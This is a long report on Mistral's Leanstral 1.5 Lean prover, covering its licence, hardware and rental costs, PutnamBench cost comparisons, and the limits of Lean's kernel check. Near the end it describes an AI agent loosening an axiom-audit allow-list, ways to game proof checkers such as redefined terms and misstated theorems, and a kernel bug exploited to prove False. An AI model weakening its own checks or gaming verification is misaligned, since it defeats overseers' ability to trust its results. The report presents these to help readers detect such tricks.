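SPDX's text of the licence describes the copyright permission as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Retiring the free endpoint did not affect that permission, which covers the model's files rather than the hosted service. Even if Mistral deleted the files from Hugging Face, where it published them, or released a future Leanstral under stricter terms, anyone with a copy of version 1.5 could still use it and upload it elsewhere. At least one user has already re-uploaded the model with Mistral's description.

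Leanstral 1.5's Apache 2.0 licence has no revenue limit, so a bank or an aircraft maker can use the model on the same terms as a student. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for a different model, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or to their employees.

### The extra sentence in the model card

Below the licence line in the model card, Mistral AI adds that nobody may use the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". This restricts users very little, since the law already forbids such violations. If a user has Leanstral translate a copyrighted textbook into Lean and publishes the result without permission, the textbook's author may have a claim with or without Mistral's sentence.

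If the sentence is a condition of the licence, Mistral itself could argue that a user who infringes someone else's rights has also lost the right to use the model. The standard Apache text has no such condition. If the sentence is only a reminder, it changes nothing. The card doesn't make clear which it is, so a cautious company might ask Mistral before building a product on the model.

Under a standard clause that matters more in practice, Mistral provides the model "as is", with no promise that it is free of infringement. If Leanstral reproduces somebody's protected code from its training data, the user who publishes that code bears the risk. Users can't check for this in advance, because Mistral hasn't published the training data.

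### What Mistral released and what it kept

In its July announcement, Mistral AI calls the model "fully open-sourced". These are the parts a reader might expect to find.

| Part | Released? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Settings for running the model locally | Yes, in the model card |
| FLTEval, the benchmark built from the Fermat's Last Theorem project | Yes, in July |
| Mistral's version of SafeVerify, the proof-checking tool | Not announced, though the general tool is public |
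| Technical report on the training | Promised in March, but missing from the July announcement and the model card |
| Training data | No |
| Training code and practice environments | No |

SafeVerify compares a finished Lean file with the original theorem statements and rejects the file if, for example, a statement has changed. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes the general tool. In its July announcement, Mistral mentions using its own version but doesn't offer it for download.

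The missing technical report would have filled some of the other gaps. In March, Mistral AI said it would describe the training approach in detail, but the July announcement gives only a brief outline and the name of the reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO. It doesn't specify which theorems the model was trained on, how many there were or how much computing the training took.

Leanstral is built on the general-purpose Mistral Small 4, so even a full account of its Lean training would have left out most of the data it learned from. NVIDIA's information page for the base model, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026), lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed".

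Whether "fully open-sourced" is fair depends on what someone wants to do with the model. The Apache licence defines source as "the preferred form for making modifications". The weights are arguably that form for adapting Leanstral to a particular Lean project, and Mistral made version 1.5 by training the March model further. But someone who wants to repeat the training with different data, or check whether it included benchmark problems, needs the training data and code, which the licence doesn't oblige Mistral to publish.

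"Open weights" is therefore the more accurate description. The missing data makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't make Leanstral's proofs less trustworthy, because Lean checks each one.

### Why a small active model needs a large memory

The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bytes each one uses. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision for language models, 119 billion parameters take up 238 GB, or 119 GB at one byte each.

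Mistral released Leanstral 1.5 in FP8, a format that uses one byte per parameter, so its 119 billion parameters take up about 119 GB. A user, sahilchachra (2026), converted the files to two bytes per parameter in *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16*. The conversion makes the model work with more software, but it doubles the size without restoring any precision because, as sahilchachra points out, the originals were already 8-bit. Some guides to Mistral Small 4, which is the same size, give about 111 GB for the one-byte weights, probably because they count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

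The model uses only 6.5 billion parameters per token, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly an eighteenth and makes the model fast for its size. This doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the router chooses a new set of experts for each token and the choice isn't known in advance.

Each token uses 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, or one in 32. If routing were random, the chance that a given expert was still unused after 100 tokens would be (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. Real routers use some experts more than others, but a proof attempt can run to millions of tokens, so the server has to keep every expert ready.

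The server also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them, so memory use grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using the model at once.

Mistral AI's example command uses vLLM, a free program for running language models on a server. The command allows conversations of up to 200,000 tokens and splits the model across four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Each GPU holds about 30 GB of the weights and does part of the computation for every token. The model card doesn't specify a type of GPU, but four of the common 80 GB kind would provide 320 GB, leaving about 200 GB for working memory and overhead.

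Four GPUs are a comfortable choice, but fewer can work. *Mistral Small 4 Just Dropped*, a guide from the GPU rental company Vast.ai, recommends running Mistral Small 4 on either four H100s with 80 GB each or two H200s with 141 GB each. According to Thunder Compute, another rental company, a single H200 can load the weights but has little memory left for a conversation.

### What the hardware costs to rent

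Few people would buy such GPUs just to write proofs, but they can rent them by the hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collects posted prices from dozens of providers. The table uses its median prices for November 2026 and shows how much memory each configuration has left after loading the 119 GB of weights.

| Configuration | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Rent per hour |
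|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s | 320 GB | 201 GB | $15.68 |
| Two H200s | 282 GB | 163 GB | $9.22 |
| One B200 | 183 GB | 64 GB | $7.99 |
| One H200 | 141 GB | 22 GB | $4.61 |

Two H200s look like the best value for a small group. Renting them costs about $37 for four hours or $221 for 24 hours. However, Sarı found H200s listed at anything from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, and providers could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings.

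Users can save money by renting capacity that the provider may take back at any time. The typical discount for the H100 and H200 generation is 46%, which would bring two H200s down to about $5 an hour. If Vibe and Lean run on the user's own computer, an interruption does limited damage because the proof files are there too, though the user has to load the model again on a new machine. The cost of a proof also depends on how quickly the model works and how often it fails.

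### Smaller versions

Volunteers have made versions of Leanstral 1.5 that need less memory by quantising it, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 60 GB, but the actual files are larger because their makers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4* is an official 4-bit version of the general-purpose model, not of Leanstral. For Leanstral 1.5, sahilchachra offers an unofficial version in the same format and recommends it for people with a single GPU.

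Apple computers can run mvid's *Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B-MLX-4bit*, one of a set of versions from three to eight bits. It averages 4.59 bits per parameter and takes up about 68 GB. It keeps the routers at eight bits because small errors there can send a token to the wrong experts. mvid warns that long conversations need a lot of memory with MLX, which is a serious drawback for a model that works through long sessions of edits and error messages.

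The most detailed test comes from SEBK4C's *LEANSTRAL WHITEDWARF*, an unfinished project to shrink the model to 47 GB for a desktop computer with two 24 GB gaming GPUs and 91 GB of ordinary memory. The experts stay in ordinary memory, which is much slower than a GPU's, while the GPUs handle the rest. This works because the computer reads only a few experts for each token, so the small number of active parameters does help here. The model generated 33 tokens per second.

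At that speed, writing 2.7 million tokens, the length of Mistral's longest reported run, would take almost 23 hours. The sample settings also limit the context to 131,072 tokens. Mistral's settings for Vibe don't trigger compaction until the context is longer than that, so the user would have to lower the threshold.

Compression also seems to make the model worse at proving theorems. On 120 competition-style problems from the miniF2F benchmark, the original solved 38 within four attempts and the compressed version solved 29. Mistral reports solving all of miniF2F, so SEBK4C must have tested the model under much tighter conditions, and only the comparison between the two versions is informative. The nine-problem gap could partly be chance, but compression clearly changed the model's behaviour, because the two versions ranked the same next token as most likely only 79% of the time when given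 the same Lean text.

SEBK4C also found that when the model was compressed in seven other ways, it produced invalid numbers instead of text on Lean input but still wrote coherent everyday English. Someone who tests a compressed Leanstral by chatting with it could therefore miss a complete failure at its main task. It is safer to test it on a few theorems that the original can prove.

### Hosting by other companies

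Apache 2.0 allows any company to run Leanstral 1.5 and sell access to it, which would save users from having to rent GPUs. There is little sign that any company does this. Opper's page for a version 1.5.1 lists no working connection, and Hugging Face listed no hosting provider for mvid's version of 1.5. The hosting company FriendliAI lists sahilchachra's two-byte conversion, but it's unclear from the listing whether customers can use it without renting their own machine.

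In the model card, Mistral AI advises people to use its API if the model performs poorly on their own server, but the API endpoint has closed.

### Who can use the weights

A company with engineers who already run AI models should have little difficulty running this one. Renting a server costs little compared with an engineer's salary, and the licence allows commercial use. If the company owns the server, it can keep its confidential code on site.

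A university group can also run the model if it has access to a server with enough GPU memory or a modest budget to rent one. It also needs someone who can install vLLM and keep it running. Several people can share one server, which lowers the cost per person if they plan their sessions together.

An ordinary laptop can't run the model. Even at exactly three bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 45 GB, more than the 16 or 32 GB of memory such a laptop has. A top-end Apple laptop with 128 GB could load the 4-bit version, but would have the problem with long conversations that mvid describes. NVIDIA's small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, also has 128 GB, but users in *New MoE, perfect fit for DGX Spark?*, a forum discussion of the same-sized March model, concluded that the uncompressed version needs two of them.

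The more realistic option is to keep Vibe and Lean on the laptop and connect them to a rented server. The mathematician would have to download 119 GB of weights to that server, set up vLLM and remember to switch the machine off afterwards. That is manageable for someone comfortable with a command line, but much more work than signing up for the free endpoint, and the server costs several dollars an hour whether or not the model finds a proof.

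## What one machine-written proof costs

Mistral puts the cost of running Leanstral 1.5 on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, at about $4 per problem. In its July announcement, the company compares this with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 and $54 to $68 for Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover. The $4 figure is plausible, and Leanstral was much cheaper than both. But an even cheaper prover with a similar score already existed, and within months a general-purpose model solved every problem in the set for about the same price as Leanstral.

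### The benchmark and the score

The Putnam Competition is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The median score is typically zero out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). The University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* contains 672 Putnam problems, written as Lean 4 statements that a prover has to prove.

Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements by hand over several months, according to the accompanying paper, *PutnamBench* (2024). Many Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or a formula. The benchmark stores these answers separately, so a prover can be asked to find the answer and prove it, or just to prove an answer it is given. The public leaderboard results discussed here are for the second, easier version.

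When the benchmark came out in July 2024, its co-creator Tsoukalas (2024) reported that existing methods had solved one of the 640 Lean problems then in the set. By January 2026, the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) credited Aleph with 668 solved problems and Seed-Prover 1.5 with 581. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587, or 87%, which was a strong score but not a record, so price matters a great deal to Mistral's case.

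Mistral says Leanstral beat Seed-Prover by seven problems, 587 to 580, but Leanstral solved a slightly smaller share of its problem set. Its 587 out of 672 is 87.4%, while *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives its 580 as 87.9%, which implies a set of 660. The two scores are best treated as a tie.

### What "$4 per problem" covers

The announcement doesn't specify whether $4 is the average over all 672 problems or only the 587 solved ones. If it covers all 672, the whole run cost about $2,700, or $4.58 per solved problem. If it covers only the solved problems, those cost about $2,350 in total, and the $4 figure leaves out the 85 failures.

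The cost of a proof can vary widely depending on how failed attempts are counted. Suppose a prover spends $1 on a problem it solves and $9 on one it doesn't. Its cost is $5 per problem attempted, $10 per finished proof, or $1 per proof if the developers ignore the failure. *h1*, a study from Meta (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), points out that published prices for Lean provers mix these conventions.

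Leanstral uses many tokens on problems it fails to solve because it keeps trying until it reaches its token limit. If it used the full 32 million tokens on each of the 85 unsolved problems, it consumed 2.7 billion tokens without producing a proof.

### The missing token price

Mistral's endpoint was free, so the $4 figure must be based on an assumed price, which the announcement doesn't give. It was most likely the price of Mistral Small 4, the general-purpose model with the same architecture as Leanstral 1.5. Moalla and colleagues used that price to calculate the cost of Leanstral 1.5 in their own tests. They cite a technical report by Mistral's Leanstral team but still needed a substitute price, which suggests that there was no official one.

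AI companies charge different rates for text the model reads and text it writes. They also discount cached input, which is text the server processed in an earlier call. The sums below use Small 4's rates.

| Type of token | Price per million | What $4 buys | Cost of 32 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $0.60 | 6.7 million | $19.20 |
| New input | $0.15 | 26.7 million | $4.80 |
| Cached input | $0.015 | 267 million | $0.48 |

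An average of $4 fits within these limits, since most solved problems would have stopped well short of 32 million tokens. Mistral may therefore have based its figure on Small 4's rates, but it could also have used the cost of its own GPUs.

Caching greatly affects the cost because an agent resends the whole conversation with every call. Mistral's longest reported run was 2.7 million tokens. If that count includes each piece of text once, half of it is output, and each call adds 2,000 tokens, the run takes 1,350 calls and the model rereads about 79 million tokens in total. The run would then cost about $2 if the server caches all the rereading and $13 if it caches none. Moalla and colleagues measured an average cache rate of 65% in their tests of Leanstral.

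The free endpoint has closed, and Mistral doesn't sell Leanstral's tokens at Small 4's rates or any other, so users have to rent a server. At the $9.22 an hour quoted earlier for two H200 GPUs, $4 pays for about 26 minutes. To match Mistral's average of $4 a problem, the server would have to finish all 672 problems in about 12 days. It would probably have to run many proofs at once, which a mathematician with one lemma can't do, though a company with a long list of theorems can.

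### Falling returns on extra tokens

Leanstral solves 44 problems with a budget of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with 4 million, but the gain per extra token falls with each increase in the budget.

| Increase in tokens per attempt | Additional problems solved | Additional problems per extra million tokens | Maximum extra tokens per additional problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 200,000 | 200 | 1,333 | 3.8 million |
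| 200,000 to 1 million | 249 | 311 | 11 million |
| 1 million to 4 million | 94 | 31 | 46 million |

The last column is calculated as if every problem still unsolved at the lower budget used all the extra tokens in all eight attempts. If all those tokens are priced as output at Small 4's rate, the maximum cost of an additional solution rises from about $2 in the first step to $27 in the last. Costs therefore vary widely around the $4 average between easy and hard problems.

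Mistral calls this the strongest test-time scaling it has seen from a formal-reasoning model, meaning that the score keeps rising as the model gets more computing time per problem. The score does keep rising, but further gains take ever larger increases in the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added about 100 solved problems up to 1 million tokens and about 47 after that. Other provers behave similarly. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports that a system that repeatedly revises its plan for each proof solved 200 problems with the first plan and 508 after 16 rounds of revision, also with roughly equal gains per doubling.

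The 4-million-token setting is a poor starting point for users. A limit of 1 million tokens per attempt cuts the maximum spending to a quarter, and Leanstral still solves 84% of the problems it solves with the full budget.

### The comparison with Seed-Prover and Aleph

ByteDance gave Seed-Prover's computing time as 10 H20-days per problem, or 240 hours on one Nvidia H20 GPU, but did not publish a cost in dollars. Mistral's $300 figure therefore implies a price of $1.25 an hour. That rate is hardly inflated, given that the more powerful H100 rented for a median of $3.92 an hour in November.

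The weaker assumption is that Seed-Prover used all 240 hours on every problem. Mistral describes the 10 H20-days as a budget, and for a separate test the Seed-Prover paper calls 40 H20-days a maximum. Easy problems may have finished early, which would make the real average lower than $300. But even a tenth of that estimate, $30, is more than seven times Leanstral's price. Outsiders can't measure the true cost because ByteDance had not released Seed-Prover's code or weights, as Xue and Zhu (2026) discussed on Lean's chat forum.

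Aleph's prices come from its developer, but they cover more problems. The $54 figure is from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), a December report on 637 solved problems. The $68 figure is from the January update, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which reports 668. An earlier run with a $100 limit per problem solved 500 problems for an average of $23.

If each average covers all the problems solved up to that point, the 137 problems that took Aleph from 500 to 637 solved cost about $167 each, and the next 31 cost about $356 each. Leanstral solved few or none of the problems at this expensive end. At Leanstral's score of 587, Aleph's average would have been between $23 and $54. Leanstral would still be roughly 6 to 13 times cheaper, compared with the 14 to 17 times Mistral's figures imply.

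The more serious problem is Mistral's comparison with Goedel-Architect, a prover published in June. Mistral cited the score of the version without natural-language guidance, which solved 508 problems, but not its price, which was only $0.44 per problem according to Moalla and colleagues. With guidance and four attempts, Goedel-Architect solved 597 problems, ten more than Leanstral, at $1.47 each, about a third of Leanstral's price.

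Mistral set guided provers apart because they work "under different conditions". In Goedel-Architect, the guidance consists of proof sketches in ordinary mathematical English, which a separate set of programs produces with DeepSeek models. Mistral's distinction would be a strong objection if people had written the sketches, but someone who wants a checked proof has little reason to care whether the software writes a sketch first.

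There is some outside support for Leanstral's low price. Moalla and colleagues compared it with two of Google's Gemini models on 100 PutnamBench problems, counting the cost of failures and pricing Leanstral at Small 4's rates. Leanstral was the cheapest of the three for solving up to 72 problems. Beyond that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the better choice, and it eventually solved 99. The test used Meta's software instead of Mistral Vibe, so it doesn't confirm the 587 or the $4. It does show that Leanstral is good value on the easier part of the benchmark. (Mistral also claims a cost advantage on FLTEval, its own benchmark of repository work.)

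### Prices in late 2026

Several provers have now solved all 672 problems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) solved them with Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, at an average of $4.72 per problem. The table compares this result with others. The h1 in the table is Meta's software for connecting a general model to Lean.

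| Prover | Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI's agent | DeepSeek V4 | 672 | $0.17 | Lwin |
| h1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Goedel-Architect, guided | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 597 | $1.47 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | about $4 | Mistral AI |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | Claude Opus 5 | 672 | $4.72 | Lwin |
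| Goedel-Architect, July version | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 | Moalla and colleagues |
| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 672 | $17.86 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 | Lwin |
| Aleph Prover | Not stated | 672 | $73.98 | Logical Intelligence |

Opus 5's $4.72 is almost the same as Leanstral's $4.58 per solved problem, and it includes about 85 problems that Leanstral could not solve. Anyone with an Anthropic account can also pay for Opus 5 by usage, without running a server. A user who wants open weights can use DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved slightly more problems than Leanstral for about a quarter of the price. However, it has 284 billion parameters to Leanstral's 119 billion, so it is harder to run privately.

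NEAR AI's $0.17 is the lowest price, about a sixth of what Moalla and colleagues spent per problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its agent solved 74 more problems. Lwin's table describes it only as an agent with shell access that retries, so it is unclear whether the average includes the failed tries. If it does, the cost of a Putnam proof fell to less than a twentieth of Leanstral's within about two months.

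Later provers also had a slightly better set of problems. While working on the benchmark, Aleph found errors in 28 statements, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all the corrections. A prover can't prove a statement that is false because of a typing mistake, so errors in the benchmark may have caused some of Leanstral's 85 failures.

The software around the model can affect the price of a proof as much as the model does. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in two systems on the same 1972 problem. In AxProverBase, one of the provers Mistral chose for comparison, the model writes a complete new proof after each round of errors. It failed after 287 attempts to compile a proof, which cost $20.01. In h1, which lets the model make small edits to a saved file, it solved the problem for $0.15. Leanstral also makes small edits to a saved file, so part of its advantage over older provers probably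 comes from this method rather than its specialist training.

### What the price leaves out

PutnamBench provides theorems that someone has already stated. A second person checked each statement, which took ten minutes on average. At $30 an hour, that check alone costs $5, more than Leanstral's proof, and writing the statement takes further time. Despite the checks, at least 28 of the 672 statements (4%) contained errors.

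A mathematician with a new theorem has to pay this cost again, and Leanstral does little to reduce it. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical language, many at research level, and asked for Lean versions. With four attempts, Leanstral 1.5 produced a Lean theorem with the right meaning only 15.7% of the time. Further training and new software around the model raised this to 36.7%, at $0.32 per attempt.

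Four attempts at that price cost $1.28, which works out to about $3.50 per correct theorem. Someone still has to determine which theorems are correct. Jana and colleagues reached a higher success rate, 79.8%, by adding their system to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but each attempt then cost $1.55.

Review accounts for $1.20 of Lwin's $4.72. A second AI session, which sees the finished proof but not the first session's work, recompiles the proof and looks for tricks such as a weakened statement or a redefined term. It approved 662 of the 672 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. Both sessions use the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors, and a careful user would want a person to check the statement too. Having a person read the proofs would cost far more, since Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and the longest has 7,598.

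Proofs like these often need tidying before they are worth keeping in a library. *Par for the Proof* (2026) reports shortening ten PutnamBench proofs by 93% to 99%, which gives an idea of how much unnecessary material a machine-written proof can contain. In *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026), AI models clean up existing Lean proofs under a limit of $3 per proof and typically spend about $2.80, more than half of what it costs to have Leanstral write one.

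A proof that stays in use also needs repairs. A working project has to update Lean and Mathlib, and an update can break a proof by renaming a lemma or changing how a tactic behaves. A 900-line proof has more places to break than a 50-line one. Benchmarks avoid this problem by staying on one version of Lean and Mathlib. PutnamBench prices exclude repairs because they cover only the work done until Lean first accepts the proof.

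## What Lean's check guarantees about a machine-written proof

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. This strong guarantee makes a cheap machine-written proof worth having. But the theorem may not mean what its author intended, and in July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a bug that made it accept a false proof.

### What the kernel establishes

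In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, much as 5 is a term of the type of natural numbers. The kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If they match, the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses.

Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, just like 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type.

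These axioms are about as safe as ordinary set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when the same is true of standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets, added. Bresolin and Mamino also proved that Lean and this extended set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

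An inelegant proof can still pass Lean's check, because pointless steps don't make a valid proof invalid. After an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November, a critic objected that part of it was trivially true and that the kernel "has checked how the term was assembled, not that the argument holds". *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof, checking how the term was assembled is the same as checking that the argument holds.

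The paper also distinguishes whether a statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the statement means what people think it means. If the software works, a successful kernel check shows that the statement follows from the axioms, but not that people have understood its meaning correctly.

### A false theorem that Lean would reject

Leanstral's own model card contains a false theorem. Mistral AI shows how the model replies to a request about transition rules when it has no tools and so can't run Lean. The model defines a simple counter and states a lemma about it. In slightly rearranged notation, they read:

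```lean
inductive CounterTrans : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | valid (n : Nat) : CounterTrans n (n + 1)

lemma reach_positive (n : Nat) (h : n > 0) : CounterTrans 0 n
```

`CounterTrans a b` means that the counter can go from a to b in one transition, and the only rule lets it go from n to n + 1. According to the lemma, the counter can go from 0 to any positive number in one transition. The model gives no proof, only a comment that the proof is "now trivial (by induction)".

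The lemma is true for n = 1 but false for n = 2, because the only transition from 0 leads to 1. No proof exists, so Lean would reject any attempted proof the model wrote.

Earlier in the same reply, the model tried to prove a version in which the counter could also double. That lemma also fails at n = 2, because doubling 0 gives 0. The model stopped partway through the proof and attributed the failure to "simplification issues" rather than to the lemma being false.

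The model probably meant that the counter can reach every positive number through a chain of transitions. This needs another definition:

```lean
inductive Reach : Nat → Nat → Prop
| refl : ∀ a, Reach a a
| step : ∀ a b c, Reach a b → CounterTrans b c → Reach a c
```

The claim that `Reach 0 n` holds for every n is now true, and induction proves it. The counter starts at 0, and if it can reach n, one more transition takes it to n + 1. Lean's rejection of the original lemma would have alerted the user to a problem, but the user or the model would still have had to trace it to the statement.

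### A badly stated theorem that Lean accepts

Lean gives no such warning when a badly stated theorem happens to be true. In December, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is a simplified version of the trick:

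```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (even : Even n) (large : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The statement therefore doesn't require p + q to equal n, although it seems to. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n from 6 upwards, and the last line is a complete proof. The proof never uses the assumption that n is even, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

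All six kernels on a public Lean checking site accepted Karazoupis's version. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers and found that it added up to only one of them. The kernels made no mistake, because the theorem they checked is true, but that theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

Honest authors make similar errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists missing assumptions and the use of natural numbers where the problem needs integers.

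Another danger is that a theorem's assumptions may contradict each other. A theorem about every number that is both above 5 and below 3 is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such numbers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a real case involving a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The Lean statement had passed a test that translates it back into ordinary language and checks whether the meaning has changed. A review of the proof then found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other. The project now also replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

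### Misleading definitions

A theorem statement can look right and still be wrong because of a definition elsewhere. In Mathlib, `IsGreatest` means that an element belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. Lwin points out that if a proof file redefines `IsGreatest` to require only membership, the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Under the new definition, 1 is a "greatest" element of {1, 2, 3}.

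A definition can also be wrong by accident, and advanced mathematics needs many definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Kevin Buzzard's *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026), the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

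Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a random error in a definition will often make a theorem false, as in Leanstral's counter example. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because some errors make a theorem easier to prove.

Even a correct Lean statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a different argument that works. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but someone who wants to learn from the written argument can't rely on the Lean check to confirm it.

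### Extra axioms and tampering

Lean lets users declare new axioms, including false ones. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing.

AI agents sometimes interfere with this check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalised a result from quantum computing theory. An automatic audit compared the axioms in use with an approved list, and one agent loosened the list. Another audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and this was the only such case recorded in the project. An axiom audit can't detect an unproved claim that an agent adds to the theorem as an assumption, so someone still has to read the theorem's statement.

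Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a hostile file can interfere with the software that checks it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. Users should therefore check Leanstral's proofs as carefully as they would a stranger's, though this doesn't mean that Leanstral tries to deceive anyone.

For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits how the code can affect the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

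### SafeVerify and Mistral's version of it

SafeVerify does a similar job and is the tool Mistral adapted for training. It compares two compiled Lean files. The target file contains the theorem statements, usually with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission is supposed to fill them in. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify runs both files through the kernel again and checks that:

- every theorem and definition in the target also appears in the submission, with the same name and type;
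- the submission has not changed any complete definition;
- the submission uses only the three standard axioms;
- no definition carries the label `partial` or `unsafe`, which exempts code from some of Lean's usual rules.

SafeVerify would catch the redefined `IsGreatest`, because the theorem's type would no longer match the one in the target file. It would miss the false Goldbach theorem if the error were already in the target file. It also doesn't recheck imported files, and its documentation recommends compiling in a separate sandbox.

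The comparison matters in training because Leanstral could edit the project files. If it had earned a reward whenever the project compiled, it could have learned to replace a hard theorem with an easy one. Mistral AI therefore checked the results against a list of target theorems.

Mistral hasn't explained why it made its own version (a fork) of SafeVerify. The fork's page on Reservoir has a shortened copy of the original description and doesn't mention any changes. One likely reason is compatibility, since the original has separate branches for the Lean versions that other AI provers used. Mistral may also have needed better support for projects with many files.

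### The July 2026 kernel bug

All these checks depend on the kernel working correctly. If a bug lets it accept a proof of `False`, which should have no proof, any other statement can be proved from `False`.

Lean had two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug did not affect comparator.

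Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

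On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check in its handling of nested data types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error. Exploiting it required a program that sent the faulty definition straight to the kernel.

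Nanoda did make the missing check, but the old copy had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge that the kernel bug was exploitable even with comparator.

The episode raised doubts about the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compares the extra checking to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from false theorems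 that people had believed.

Lean's developers have since made independent checking much easier. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that any set of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's checking code, but not in the compiler that turns that code into a program. A Rust version of con-leche reduces the risk of compiler errors.

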